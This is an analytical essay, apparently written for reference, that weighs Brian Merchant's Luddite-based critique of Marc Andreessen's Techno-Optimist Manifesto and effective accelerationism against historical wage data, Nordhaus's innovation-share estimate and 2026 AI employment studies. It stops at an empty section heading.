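# Brian Merchant's critique of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto and accelerationism

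## Andreessen's manifesto and Merchant's reply

On 16 October 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay in praise of technology and free markets, on the website of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argued that everything good follows from growth, that technology is the only lasting source of growth, and that slowing the development of artificial intelligence causes deaths. He named the Luddites among the people who had resisted progress. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke selected machines from 1811 to 1816, and their name later came to mean anyone hostile to technology. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who had just published a history of the Luddites, replied in an interview that month that Andreessen was wrong about them and that the manifesto's ideology was about 200 years old.

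Merchant was the technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times from January 2023 until January 2024, when the paper laid off more than a fifth of its newsroom. Merchant's history, *Blood in the Machine: The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech*, came out in 2023, and Merchant now writes a newsletter of the same name. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, Merchant says the newsletter's series "AI Killed My Job" draws on conversations with hundreds of workers. Andreessen first made a fortune in the 1990s with the Netscape web browser, later co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and has sat on Facebook's board. Vice's *Major tech investor calls architect of fascism a saint in unhinged manifesto* lists Facebook, Airbnb, Lyft and Skype among the firm's investments. The firm also invests in AI companies,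 and led a funding round for the chatbot maker Character.AI in March 2023, so Andreessen had a financial stake in the question the manifesto addresses.

### The manifesto's argument

The essay is 5,221 words long, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), and many of its short paragraphs open with "We believe". It contains a chain of reasoning, although the format makes it look like a list of creeds.

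In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that growth is progress, and that a society that stops growing falls into zero-sum thinking, infighting and eventually collapse. He identifies only three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he considers technology the only source that can last. In his account, technology raises productivity by getting more output from fewer inputs. Prices then fall, demand expands, and workers and capital move on to more valuable things. Andreessen concludes that more technology can solve any material problem.

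Andreessen then argues for markets over central planning. He borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a central planner can never gather all the knowledge spread among buyers and sellers, while prices convey it automatically. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces. The other 98% goes to society, which in Andreessen's view makes innovation philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

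Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine, a phrase he credits to the philosopher Nick Land. He argues that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend, which creates demand for new goods, and entrepreneurs hire people and buy machines to make them. He writes that this upward spiral has run for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites", the essay's only mention of the Luddites.

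Andreessen's claims about jobs and wages matter most for Merchant's reply. Andreessen argues that markets set wages by marginal productivity, the amount one more worker adds to output, so technology "drives wages up, not down". He says 300 years of history prove this. He also argues that David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology, and that job growth can continue forever because human wants are infinite.

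Both theories prove less than Andreessen needs. Ricardo showed that two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything, but the standard version of his model assumes that everyone has work and sets no lower limit on the wage at which the weaker party trades. Under marginal productivity theory, a machine can raise output per worker while reducing what an additional skilled worker adds, because a cheaper worker can now do the same job. Nordhaus's 98% is a total for everybody except the innovator, so it lumps together the customer who pays less for stockings and the stocking-maker who has lost a trade. Theory alone therefore cannot settle who gains from a particular machine, or how soon. None of this shows that wages do fall, and over the long run they have risen enormously.

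Andreessen then turns to AI, which he calls a "universal problem solver". He argues that it can save lives "if we let it", and gives car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death it could fix. In the essay's best-known passage, he writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing.

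Andreessen does not estimate how many deaths he has in mind or weigh them against any deaths that AI might cause, so every delay counts as a net loss of life. A regulator who holds back a faulty diagnostic system for six months may save some patients and lose others, but Andreessen's rule counts only those lost. His charge is also broader than 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, suggests. The headline mentions only regulation, but Andreessen's phrase "any deceleration" would also cover a company's decision to wait, or a strike by workers who did not want the software.

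The section near the end headed "The Enemy" is where Andreessen "jumps the shark", according to the Axios writer. Andreessen says the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under names such as "existential risk" (the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects), "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He singles out the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until its backers have shown it to be safe, as "deeply immoral". His list also includes central planning, bureaucracy, the ivory tower, corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels. He says people who hold the bad ideas suffer from resentment, and that techno-optimists should help them out of it.

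### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose members want people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible through markets. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a user called Beff Jezos announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, to a mixture of approval and bafflement. The account, then anonymous, belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whom Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* names as one of the movement's leaders.

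The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give money where it does the most good. Accelerationists would rather put the money back into technology companies. According to a Mother Jones article by Breland, the Jezos account called charity "a waste" because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. In *Merchants of Death*, Breland reports that believers treat profit-driven innovation as a moral good, and traces the idea back to Nick Land. Land's views are far to the right, and current proponents distance themselves from him.

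Andreessen keeps less distance from Land, who supplies the manifesto's central image and appears on its closing list of "patron saints", the thinkers Andreessen recommends in lieu of notes. The manifesto never uses the phrase "effective accelerationism", but it clearly signals sympathy with the movement. Andreessen writes "We believe in accelerationism" and defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". The first two patron saints, ahead of Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, are @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two anonymous accounts that the 404 Media reporter identified as leaders of the movement. The same reporter noted that Andreessen had "e/acc" in his Twitter name, and that his language of acceleration and deceleration matched the movement's habit of calling its opponents "decels".

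### What Merchant said

Merchant's documented reply consists of a few sentences from an interview in that 404 Media article. No column, newsletter or post by Merchant about the manifesto is known from October 2023.

Merchant's reply opens by saying that "This ideology has existed for about 200 years," but it does not spell out what the ideology is. He gave a fuller version three months later in *Why You Should Be a Luddite*, a conversation with Current Affairs editor Robinson (2024). Merchant said that Adam Smith's ideas caught on among the English elite in the years before the Luddite rising. Owners became interested in dividing labour into small tasks, new machines made that easier, and the two together produced the factory. In the 2026 podcast, Merchant said that what was new in the period was the belief that dividing labour and pursuing money was virtuous.

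Andreessen would probably accept most of that ancestry. He lists both Smith and Ricardo among the manifesto's patron saints, quotes Smith on the butcher, the brewer and the baker, and says that people properly glorified technology "for hundreds of years". An idea also doesn't become false by being old. If Merchant's remark has critical force, it comes from the suggestion that these beliefs suited the first factory owners and were presented as the interest of everyone. Merchant asserted this to 404 Media but did not argue for it.

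Merchant's second point is that "the real Luddites, not the cartoon Luddites of Andreessen and his cohort" had no quarrel with technology itself. He said they were protesting uses of it that forced them into factories, put them under someone else's command and made them compete for ever lower wages. They saw the first industrial capitalists turn machinery into "a form of control". If this history is right, the manifesto's one line about Luddites misdescribes them, because it has them howling at progress in general when they were objecting to the terms on which particular owners brought particular machines into their trade.

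Merchant's third point is that few of today's critics wish Google out of existence. They want "more say in how these technologies affect their lives" and an end to the worst abuses of monopoly and labour exploitation, "same as 200 years ago". Andreessen also lists monopolies among his enemies, but he disagrees about the remedy. He writes that markets prevent monopolies, whereas the critics Merchant describes are living with Google, a monopoly that markets have not prevented.

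Merchant's examples to Robinson clarify the vague phrase "more say." One was a driver-owned ride-hailing app that shows drivers what they need to know before they accept a trip. Another was an image generator whose makers ask artists for consent and pay them. In each case the technology stays, but the drivers or artists help set the terms.

A defender of the manifesto could answer that asking artists for permission takes time, and that if delay causes deaths, so does consultation. Merchant's remarks in October 2023 do not address this argument, nor do they mention the "murder" passage, effective accelerationism, or even AI by name. The writer and academic Dave Karpf gave a better reply the same week. In *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?*, he wrote, "Technology isn't a dial," meaning that people can change its direction as well as its speed. For example, a government could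 speed AI up by heavily funding AI chip production while also protecting copyright and patient privacy.

Karpf's argument does not entirely remove the trade-off. One of his examples is an audit for biased data before a large government agency deploys a system, and an audit takes time. But auditing software that screens benefit claims does not delay any cures. Andreessen's charge depends on treating AI as a single thing that moves at a single speed. If its uses are considered separately, he would have to show for each one that waiting kills people. He might be able to show this for a cancer drug, but it is hard to see how he could for most of the uses that workers complain about.

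Several points in the 404 Media article are the reporter's, not Merchant's. The reporter wrote that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since hardly anybody opposes technology as such, and that leaving decisions about technology to "markets" favours venture capitalists over everyone else. The reporter also inferred that venture capitalists "stand to gain the most by limiting the conversation around AI". Merchant's next words, "Those are the people that are now facing criticism", come straight after that inference and seem to endorse it, but Merchant had probably been talking about the heirs of the early industrialists. Merchant does clearly object to the power of investors in general. An essay Merchant wrote while still at the Los Angeles Times criticised an "antidemocratic model" in which "a handful of billionaires and venture capital firms" decide the shape of the future, and called for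 antitrust enforcement and new regulation.

Other critics that month raised different objections. Ezra Klein's New York Times column of 26 October, quoted at length in New Savanna's *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023), called the manifesto "reactionary futurism", which combines a sour view of present society with a starry-eyed view of the future. Klein granted that regulators had been too heavy-handed with nuclear power, but noted that Andreessen left out solar, wind and batteries, where public policy had worked. He also warned that the manifesto's contempt would turn people against growth. Karpf recognised the optimism of 1990s Wired magazine in the manifesto and asked why thirty years of results had not changed it. Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *The religion of techno-optimism*, read the manifesto as a statement of faith that justifies the power of tech billionaires, and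 emphasised its debt to Filippo Marinetti, the Italian Futurist whose movement embraced fascism. Marx and Karpf shared Merchant's sympathy for the Luddites; Marx wanted a renewed Luddite movement, and Karpf recommended Merchant's book and declared that "we should all be Luddites today". Of these critics, only Merchant traced the manifesto back to the first factory owners, which places it on the employers' side of a very old argument about work.

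## What the Luddites opposed, and whether technology repaid them

Merchant's brief comments to 404 Media summarize a history he has told at length elsewhere. He argues that the Luddites were skilled users of machines, broke only the machines that harmed them, and went to Parliament first, and that the state, not the market, defeated them. If he is right, the factory owners' victory does not prove that the Luddites misjudged their own interests or that the new machinery could be used in only one way.

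### Merchant's history of the Luddites

Cloth workers were the largest group of workers in England outside farming. They used machines to knit stockings, weave cloth or finish it, mostly at home or in small shops. Merchant told Robinson that they "were technologists themselves, basically". Robinson recalled a device from Merchant's book that workers wanted and employers did not. It counted the threads in a piece of cloth, so weavers could have used it to prove the quality of their work.

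According to Merchant, the Luddites opposed only machinery they called "hurtful to commonality". In 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine*, a 2023 podcast interview, he said that before a raid they sent the owner a letter telling him to take down the offending machines. If the owner refused, they came at night and smashed the wide frames, gig mills or shearing frames, but left the handlooms and other long-established machines alone.

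Surviving letters support much, but not all, of this. The historian Adrian Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, writes that the quarrel in Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, was about customary practices and piece rates more than machines. In 1812 a letter writer there demanded "full fashion full price and proper size" from a hosier and threatened to hang him, but did not ask him to give up his frames. But those who wrote to a Stockport cotton manufacturer that spring vowed to destroy his dressing machines and steam looms "Let Who Will Be the Owners". Randall calls resistance to labour-saving technology the one defining feature that the regional movements shared. Merchant is right that the Luddites did not hate technology in general, but some of them wanted particular machines destroyed, whoever owned them.

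Merchant says that in the years before 1811 the cloth workers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, enforcement of the old rules on apprenticeship and quality, and a ban on paying wages in goods. They also proposed taxing the extra cloth that machines produced and using part of the money to support workers. Parliament refused and then repealed the rules. The stocking knitters, however, used petitions and machine-breaking alongside each other. Binfield (2004), who edited the Luddites' writings, records that the knitters petitioned Parliament in 1778 and rioted when it turned them down. Randall mentions a delegate who was lobbying for regulation in 1812, a year after the frame-breaking began. Unions were illegal and the workshops were scattered, so breaking machines was one of the few ways to put pressure on an employer.

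The government sent thousands of troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime. The National Archives records that 17 men, some of whom had murdered a mill owner, were hanged at York in January 1813. Merchant concludes that the state decided how industry would use the machines. In *Learning From the Luddites*, a review of Merchant's book in the Washington Free Beacon, Robert Bellafiore doubted that a movement that "lost handily" is a good model for anyone, but agreed with Merchant about the state's role.

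Binfield gives other reasons why the movement ended. The government lifted its wartime restrictions on trade, food became cheaper, and some employers made concessions on wages and machines. The use of troops also cannot explain why mill owners bought so many power looms in the 1820s, long after the hangings. The looms made cloth more cheaply, which would have attracted buyers and investors anyway. But Parliament chose the terms on which the machines came in. It sided with the owners on whether workers could bargain together, whether the law set a minimum wage, and whether people who lost their trade got compensation.

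### The wide stocking frame

The machine that Nottinghamshire's Luddites broke most often, the wide frame, shows what they objected to. On an ordinary stocking frame, a knitter made the whole stocking to shape, without a seam. A wide frame had more needles in a row and produced a broad, flat piece of fabric. Workers cut stocking shapes out of it and sewed them up at the back to make what the trade called "cut-ups". Merchant says in the Bateman and Merchant podcast that these stockings fell apart sooner because the seam gave way. According to the University of Nottingham, some sellers also passed them off as the better kind.

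The heritage website Knitting Together dates the wide frame to 1776, and Randall writes that knitters had long used it for pantaloons and other goods without dispute. The trouble began when hosiers used it for stockings. In December 1811 the Nottingham Review reported that the Luddites were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless and deceptive. The knitters also believed that their trade's royal charter permitted only fully shaped stockings and allowed the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles". This history is the best evidence for Merchant's claim that the Luddites opposed a particular use of technology, because they had tolerated the same machine for decades when it made other goods.

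Cut-ups took less skill, so women and apprentices could make them with little training, as could "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. Employers were deskilling the trade by using a machine to replace skilled workers with cheaper ones. Hosiers paid less for cut-ups, and knitters of fully shaped stockings had to compete with them. After the first attacks in March 1811, a public meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the "OLD PRICES" for fully shaped work. The agreement lasted through the summer and broke down in the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames.

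Besides the wide frame, Randall blames falling pay on a shrinking market for hosiery and lace, and on investors who had bought frames to rent out, which brought more people into the trade. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent whether they had work or not, so they were less independent than Merchant's description of cloth workers' 30-hour weeks and breaks in the garden suggests. The wide frames were in workshops in and around Nottingham, while the Luddites' targets in Manchester were in large mills, so Merchant's remark to 404 Media about workers being forced into factories fits Manchester better.

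The old rules also protected skilled workers by keeping untrained people, many of them women, out of the trade, and they kept cheap stockings off the market. Women who earned their first wages on wide frames may not have agreed with the Luddites that the machines were "hurtful to commonality."

### What happened to wages

The strongest objection to Merchant's history is Andreessen's claim that technology "drives wages up, not down". The descendants of the stocking knitters became far richer than any knitter of 1811 and had a wider choice of work. If machines made that possible, the Luddites were fighting the very thing that made their grandchildren prosperous.

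Economic historians have measured how long the gains took to reach workers. In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. He named this gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker.

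Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer data on national output and found a smaller gap. He also reported two wage estimates that were more optimistic, one by Gregory Clark and one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, but saw no good reason to prefer their data.

| Estimate | Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
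|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| Allen | 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |
| Crafts | 1770–1840 | +43.9% | +27.1% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf, cited by Crafts | 1780–1840 | not given | +35.0% |
| Clark, cited by Crafts | 1780–1840 | not given | +46.5% |

Allen and Crafts disagree about who took the gains. In Allen's account, new technology raised the demand for capital, so the profit rate roughly doubled and labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half. Owners saved and invested much of their profit. Around the middle of the century, there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output. Crafts finds that labour's share hardly changed and that profits grew at the expense of landlords' rents. He adds that in earlier times such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so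 even a small rise by 1820 was a good result.

These figures are averages, and an average can rise while one trade collapses. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) tracks the wages of cotton handloom weavers. In 1806 they earned about 240 old pence (one pound) a week, twice as much as cotton factory workers. By 1820 they earned 99 pence, and their real wages had more than halved. Handloom weavers had few other options. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, compared with 240,000 on handlooms, and real wages in the factories had also fallen by about 10%. Although Crafts has doubts about Allen's general picture, he calls the effect of mechanization on some workers "devastating" and gives the handloom weavers as the most notorious example.

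It is less certain how much of this the power loom caused. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, when more than 200,000 people wove by hand, yet the rates paid for muslin in Bolton had been falling since 1800. Weaving was easy to learn, and newcomers kept entering the trade. Merchant accepts that power looms were still rare when the protests began and argues that employers used the threat of them to push wages down. That is plausible, but the growing number of weavers would have lowered wages too, and we can't separate the two causes using the wage figures. The evidence that power looms lowered wages is much stronger after 1820, when they spread quickly.

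The weavers' earlier prosperity also came from a machine. When mills mechanized spinning in the late eighteenth century, yarn became cheap and plentiful, and employers needed far more weavers to turn it into cloth. Many displaced spinners took up the loom. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation raises wages when it creates new tasks for people or when related trades expand enough to hire them, and that workers also need bargaining power to get a share of the gains. Mechanized spinning expanded weaving in this way, but the power loom did not lead other trades to hire enough of the displaced weavers, because spinning was already mechanized and no other industry was booming.

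David Ricardo, one of Andreessen's "patron saints", told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to his main work, and wrote that his opinions had "undergone a considerable change". Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, though they note another reading, in which he still expected demand for labour to recover in the long run.

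The Luddites were right about their own lives, even though Andreessen is right about the long run. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 was 59 by 1840, when average wages were only beginning their steady climb, and the higher wages of the 1870s went to other people. Andreessen claims that 300 years of history prove him right, but he never says how long workers may have to wait for wages to rise. His "up, not down" was false for most handloom weavers throughout their working lives.

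### Cheap goods and the "third road"

Consumers also have a stake in new machines. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Merchant for the Carnegie podcast in July 2026, asked whether the conflict was really between workers and consumers. He said human interpreters are skilled but expensive and hard to schedule, and tire so quickly that a client may need two. A good translation device would delight him as a customer. Many passengers prefer Uber to taxis. Bateman also said he loves a grocery co-operative in his neighbourhood that treats its staff well, but he increasingly shops at ordinary supermarkets because the co-operative is too expensive.

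Merchant called this "a million dollar question" and admitted that he did not have the answer. He uses translation software when he travels and sees no harm in that, because a tourist spending a week in Japan would never have hired an interpreter. He objects when a company uses the software to replace translators it already employs. This distinction helps but does not settle the question, because a hospital that replaces its interpreters with software harms them but may also use the savings to serve patients who previously had no interpreter.

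Bateman said he could imagine a world without Uber but not one in which people still made textiles at home. Merchant answered that there is a "third road" between banning a technology and letting owners impose it, which is to give workers real power over how it enters their workplace. In the Luddites' time, he suggested, workers could have run the machines in workshops they controlled. He conceded that this might have meant less mass production, but he thinks people would be better off with less "cheap crap", a view that is easier to hold for someone who can afford more expensive goods.

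The Luddite-era tax on machine-made cloth is a better answer to Bateman than the workshops are. Under a tax, the machines still run and customers still get cheaper cloth, though not quite as cheap, while weavers receive some of the gain. But if Allen is right, the profits of those decades paid for the investment that later raised wages, and a heavy tax would have slowed that investment. A modest tax might still have been worth it to people whose pay had halved.

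Asked for times when a society had taken the third road, Merchant said that "industrial history kind of goes one way" and that "by and large, no, we have not gotten this right yet". His best example was the American car industry of 60 or 70 years ago, when assembly-line workers could afford houses and had good pensions. Those workers shared in the gains from automation, but that is not quite the same as deciding how the machines were introduced. For now, he puts his hopes in union contracts. He told Robinson that Hollywood's writers won their 2023 strike after refusing to let studios generate scripts with AI and pay writers less to rework them. He also cited the PEN Guild, a journalists' union whose contract requires notice and discussion before management brings in AI that would seriously affect its members' work. He said management violated the contract and the union had to pursue a complaint.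 Workers can sometimes set terms through such agreements, but the agreements protect only people who have a union, and most American workers don't.

### From stocking frames to AI

Merchant's evidence that the pattern is repeating comes mainly from "AI Killed My Job", a newsletter series based on stories he asks workers to send in. Illustrators and copywriters told him that they had lost the most work on material the public never sees, such as pictures for company presentations and internal magazines. An image that is 60% or 70% as good is enough for these uses, because nobody outside the company will complain. Translators reported that clients now want them to check AI output, and managers can then argue that checking takes less skill and deserves less pay. As with cut-up stockings, the product is cheaper and poorer, and the person who makes it is paid a lower rate.

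Merchant calls the sample "a little bit self selecting". People whose jobs AI improved have little reason to write to a series with that name, so the stories can show how displacement happens but not how common it is. He also notes that some companies blame AI for layoffs they wanted to make anyway. That weakens some of his evidence, since a worker who says AI took the job may be repeating the employer's excuse.

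Studies published in 2026 give mixed evidence on how commonly AI displaces workers. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". The Banque de France reported in October, in *Generative AI*, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November report by Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

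These results do not support a claim that AI is destroying jobs across whole economies, but they are a weaker test of Merchant's argument, which is mostly about pay, skill and bargaining power. A freelance illustrator who loses half her commissions does not appear in figures for permanent hiring, and a translator who now corrects machine output at a lower rate still counts as employed. Employment can even rise while pay falls, as it did for Britain's handloom weavers, whose number grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 while their real wages fell by more than half.

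## Accelerationism as an ideology that serves capital

The handloom weavers' losses are a reason to ask who claims that faster technology is good for everybody, and how those people would fare themselves. The full critique of accelerationism is that its supporters present what investors want (fast deployment, little regulation and no say for workers) as what humanity needs. If this is right, accelerationism is an ideology in the critical sense, a set of ideas that misrepresents one group's interests as everyone's.

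Merchant has stated parts of this argument but not the whole. In October 2023 he said how old the ideology is and what the first industrial capitalists did with machinery. He came closer in the 2026 podcast, when he said that "Luddite" was deliberately made an insult because it suited the state and the industrialists to have their opponents dismissed as foolish. But Bateman and Merchant never mention Andreessen or effective accelerationism, so applying the argument to them is an inference. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) made the connection explicitly in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, which called the manifesto's creed "a prosperity gospel for venture capitalists, founders and wannabes", whose followers believe that they will do good by doing well.

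The manifesto gives the inference some support. Andreessen writes that falling prices benefit "everyone who buys goods and services, which is to say everyone". That includes a weaver, but the weaver has to buy those goods with a wage that the loom has cut. Andreessen's list of demoralising ideas includes "stakeholder capitalism", the view that a company should answer to its workers and neighbours as well as its shareholders. He also concedes that machines take choices away from people, but says the freedom that abundance brings more than makes up for it. Merchant wants workers to have a say, and his real disagreement with Andreessen is over whether wealth can replace that.

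### From the cloth trade to Uber

Merchant traces the ideology from Adam Smith to the early factory owners. This history shows that employers have long found free-market ideas useful, but it is weak evidence against Smith, who distrusted employers. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith wrote that masters constantly combine to keep wages down and that the public should be very suspicious of any law that merchants propose. Andreessen quotes Smith but leaves these warnings out, and this omission is better evidence for Merchant's view than the history is.

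Merchant also argues that the factory owners ignored the cloth trade's laws and then told Parliament, in effect, that the technology was new and times had changed. He thinks Uber did the same, and says a critic would call "arbitrage" the company's major innovation. Taxi firms had to follow a city's taxi code and, in some cities, pay for a permit called a medallion. Uber said it was a technology company and did neither. Governments took years to ask whether someone driving 40 hours a week might be an employee.

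Some of those rules deserved to go. A cap on the number of taxi medallions protects the people who own them at the passengers' expense, much as the apprenticeship laws kept women out of skilled knitting. So breaking a rule doesn't prove that a company did harm. Merchant's example shows more clearly that Uber's managers and investors changed the terms of a trade before the public had agreed to the change. They can use accelerationism to justify this, because it treats the time spent getting agreement as the real harm.

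Uber had the money to wait for the law to catch up. Merchant says venture capital let it go ten years without having to make a profit, while it entered markets, squeezed out competitors and then raised its prices. He asks whether anyone can call this free-market capitalism. Andreessen's own standard makes that doubtful. Andreessen writes that a seller who finds no buyers must learn or leave the market, and that without this discipline "there is no limit to how crazy things can get". A company that sells rides below cost has buyers partly because its investors pay part of the fare.

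A defender could reply that the investors were risking their own money, that passengers enjoyed the cheap rides, and that many expensive new industries lose money at first. Merchant says AI companies are in a similar position, but he names none that has driven out its rivals and then raised prices. His better point is that the subsidy hides the real cost of AI software. If investors cover part of that cost, an employer who compares the software's price with a translator's fee is not comparing real costs, and the translator may lose the work to a price that the seller cannot sustain.

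### The race with China

Bateman made two security arguments to Merchant. The first is that if the United States restrains AI, other countries may deploy it without restraint and outcompete American industry. The second is that AI is a military and intelligence tool, so a rival that wins the race could use it against the United States. The manifesto makes this argument briefly when it says that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals".

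Merchant called the threat of China "90% plus specious" and said the industry uses it to pursue deregulation or, for a company with a safety-friendly image such as Anthropic, to win contracts. He also said the Luddite parallel is weaker on this point, because no other nation was racing Britain to build power looms.

Bateman granted that the companies had mostly selfish reasons for appealing to patriotism, but asked whether a voter who cares about workers should still fear that China will develop better AI. Merchant said that hardly anything worries him less. He said that China already has a "nasty surveillance state" and that the United States is no great steward of AI either, pointing to reports that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in their campaigns in Venezuela and Iran. He worries more about an "accountability sink", a term he takes from the writer Dan Davies, in which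 an officer who approves a machine's choice of target no longer feels responsible for the deaths.

That is a serious worry, but it doesn't answer Bateman, because American misuse of AI is no evidence that Chinese military superiority would be harmless. Merchant's indifference makes sense if China only gets what he calls a "big automation tool", but much less sense if AI keeps improving, as Bateman assumed.

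Still, the security case justifies less than accelerationists ask for. It supports funding military research and being wary of rules that would hold back the most capable models, but it is a poor reason to let a magazine replace its illustrators without notice. If the case covered illustration because national strength depends on productivity everywhere, it would also excuse anything else that raises output, including the working hours of 1811, and few people would accept that.

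### Who gets the other 98%

The manifesto's best answer to the charge of self-interest is Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. If investors get $2 of every $100 and everyone else gets $98, a policy that enriches investors is very good for everyone else, even if the investors are greedy.

Andreessen reports the figure correctly. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Nordhaus studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and put the innovators' share at 2.2%. He counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gain in the first year, and that these profits then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired, competitors copied the idea or something better came along. Suppose an innovation is worth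 $100 a year to society. The innovator makes $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth, while society still gains $100 each year.

But "others" includes both buyers and workers. Suppose a machine creates $100 of value and its inventor keeps $2. Buyers might gain $98 from lower prices while workers lose nothing. Or buyers might gain $138 while displaced workers lose $40 in wages, which is the case Merchant is complaining about. The net gain to others is $98 in both cases, and Nordhaus's estimate doesn't distinguish between them because he was asking whether innovation mainly lowers prices or raises profits.

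The 2% is also an average. NBER notes that drug companies with strong patents may capture a large fraction of the gains from their innovations, while the gains from better weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public, go to users. Venture capitalists look for companies that can keep more than the average. Nordhaus found some evidence that computer and software firms kept even less than older industries, which supports Andreessen's argument, but his data end before Facebook existed. Even a small share can give companies a strong reason to lobby. If AI created $10 trillion of value, 2% of it would be $200 billion.

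Andreessen calls the 98% "philanthropic", but innovators lose it to competitors and to the expiry of their patents rather than giving it away. Investors would prefer to keep more of it, and a company with a monopoly can. So the estimate is a good argument for competition, and it is consistent with the antitrust enforcement Merchant has called for.

### Supporters who are not investors

Showing that someone has a motive for making an argument doesn't refute it. A landlord who wants lower property taxes may be right about property taxes. The same applies to attacks on the motives of Merchant's side. Andreessen attributes his critics' views to resentment, and *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, which defends the manifesto's economics, blamed journalists who had soaked too long in "silly tales of 'late capitalism'". A speaker's financial stake is a reason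 to check the claim more carefully, especially when outsiders can't see the evidence, as when a company says that a safety rule will cause deaths.

Effective accelerationism also did not start with investors. In The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova traces it to late-night online conversations during the pandemic, mostly among frustrated employees of large technology companies. Guillaume Verdon, its best-known founder, quit one of those jobs, sold his car, moved in with his parents and eventually took out a loan to start a company. Supporters split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll.

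Some accelerationist beliefs have no obvious use to an investor. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* describes a strand of the movement which holds that the universe favours whatever uses up energy fastest, so humanity's purpose is to consume more of it and spread to the stars. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer who organised a gathering of about 65 people, told Dodds that building AI follows "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". The first factory owners had no such belief, so the 200-year history Merchant gives the ideology fits the manifesto's economics much better than the movement's cosmology.

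Engineers, like investors, have interests at stake. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that the movement is "a balm for researchers" who earn enormous salaries by automating other people's jobs. That is plausible for some of them. But if the critique counts every supporter as self-interested, no supporter could ever be evidence against it. Not all the investors hide the fact that some people lose out, either. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who argues that faster progress will pay for repairing the damage it does, also said he was worried about clerical workers in Pakistan and Indonesia who do outsourced jobs.

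Asparouhova defends accelerationism as a correction to years of pessimism. In her account, the public turned on the technology industry after 2016, many of its workers became ashamed of what they did, and by 2023 AI researchers were asking for limits on their own work before its harms were clear. Accelerationists wanted to restore the confidence to build things. She adds that the movement's founders have repeatedly supported research on alignment, which means making AI act in line with human welfare, but object to letting fear be the main guide.

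This is a fair account of why the movement appealed to people who had nothing to gain from a16z's investments. She also says that accelerationists want more people to take an active part in developing and overseeing technology, which sounds close to Merchant's "more say". However, her examples are mostly founders, engineers and policy experts. A translator whose employer has bought AI software could share their optimism and still have no say in how the employer uses it.

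### Money and elections since 2023

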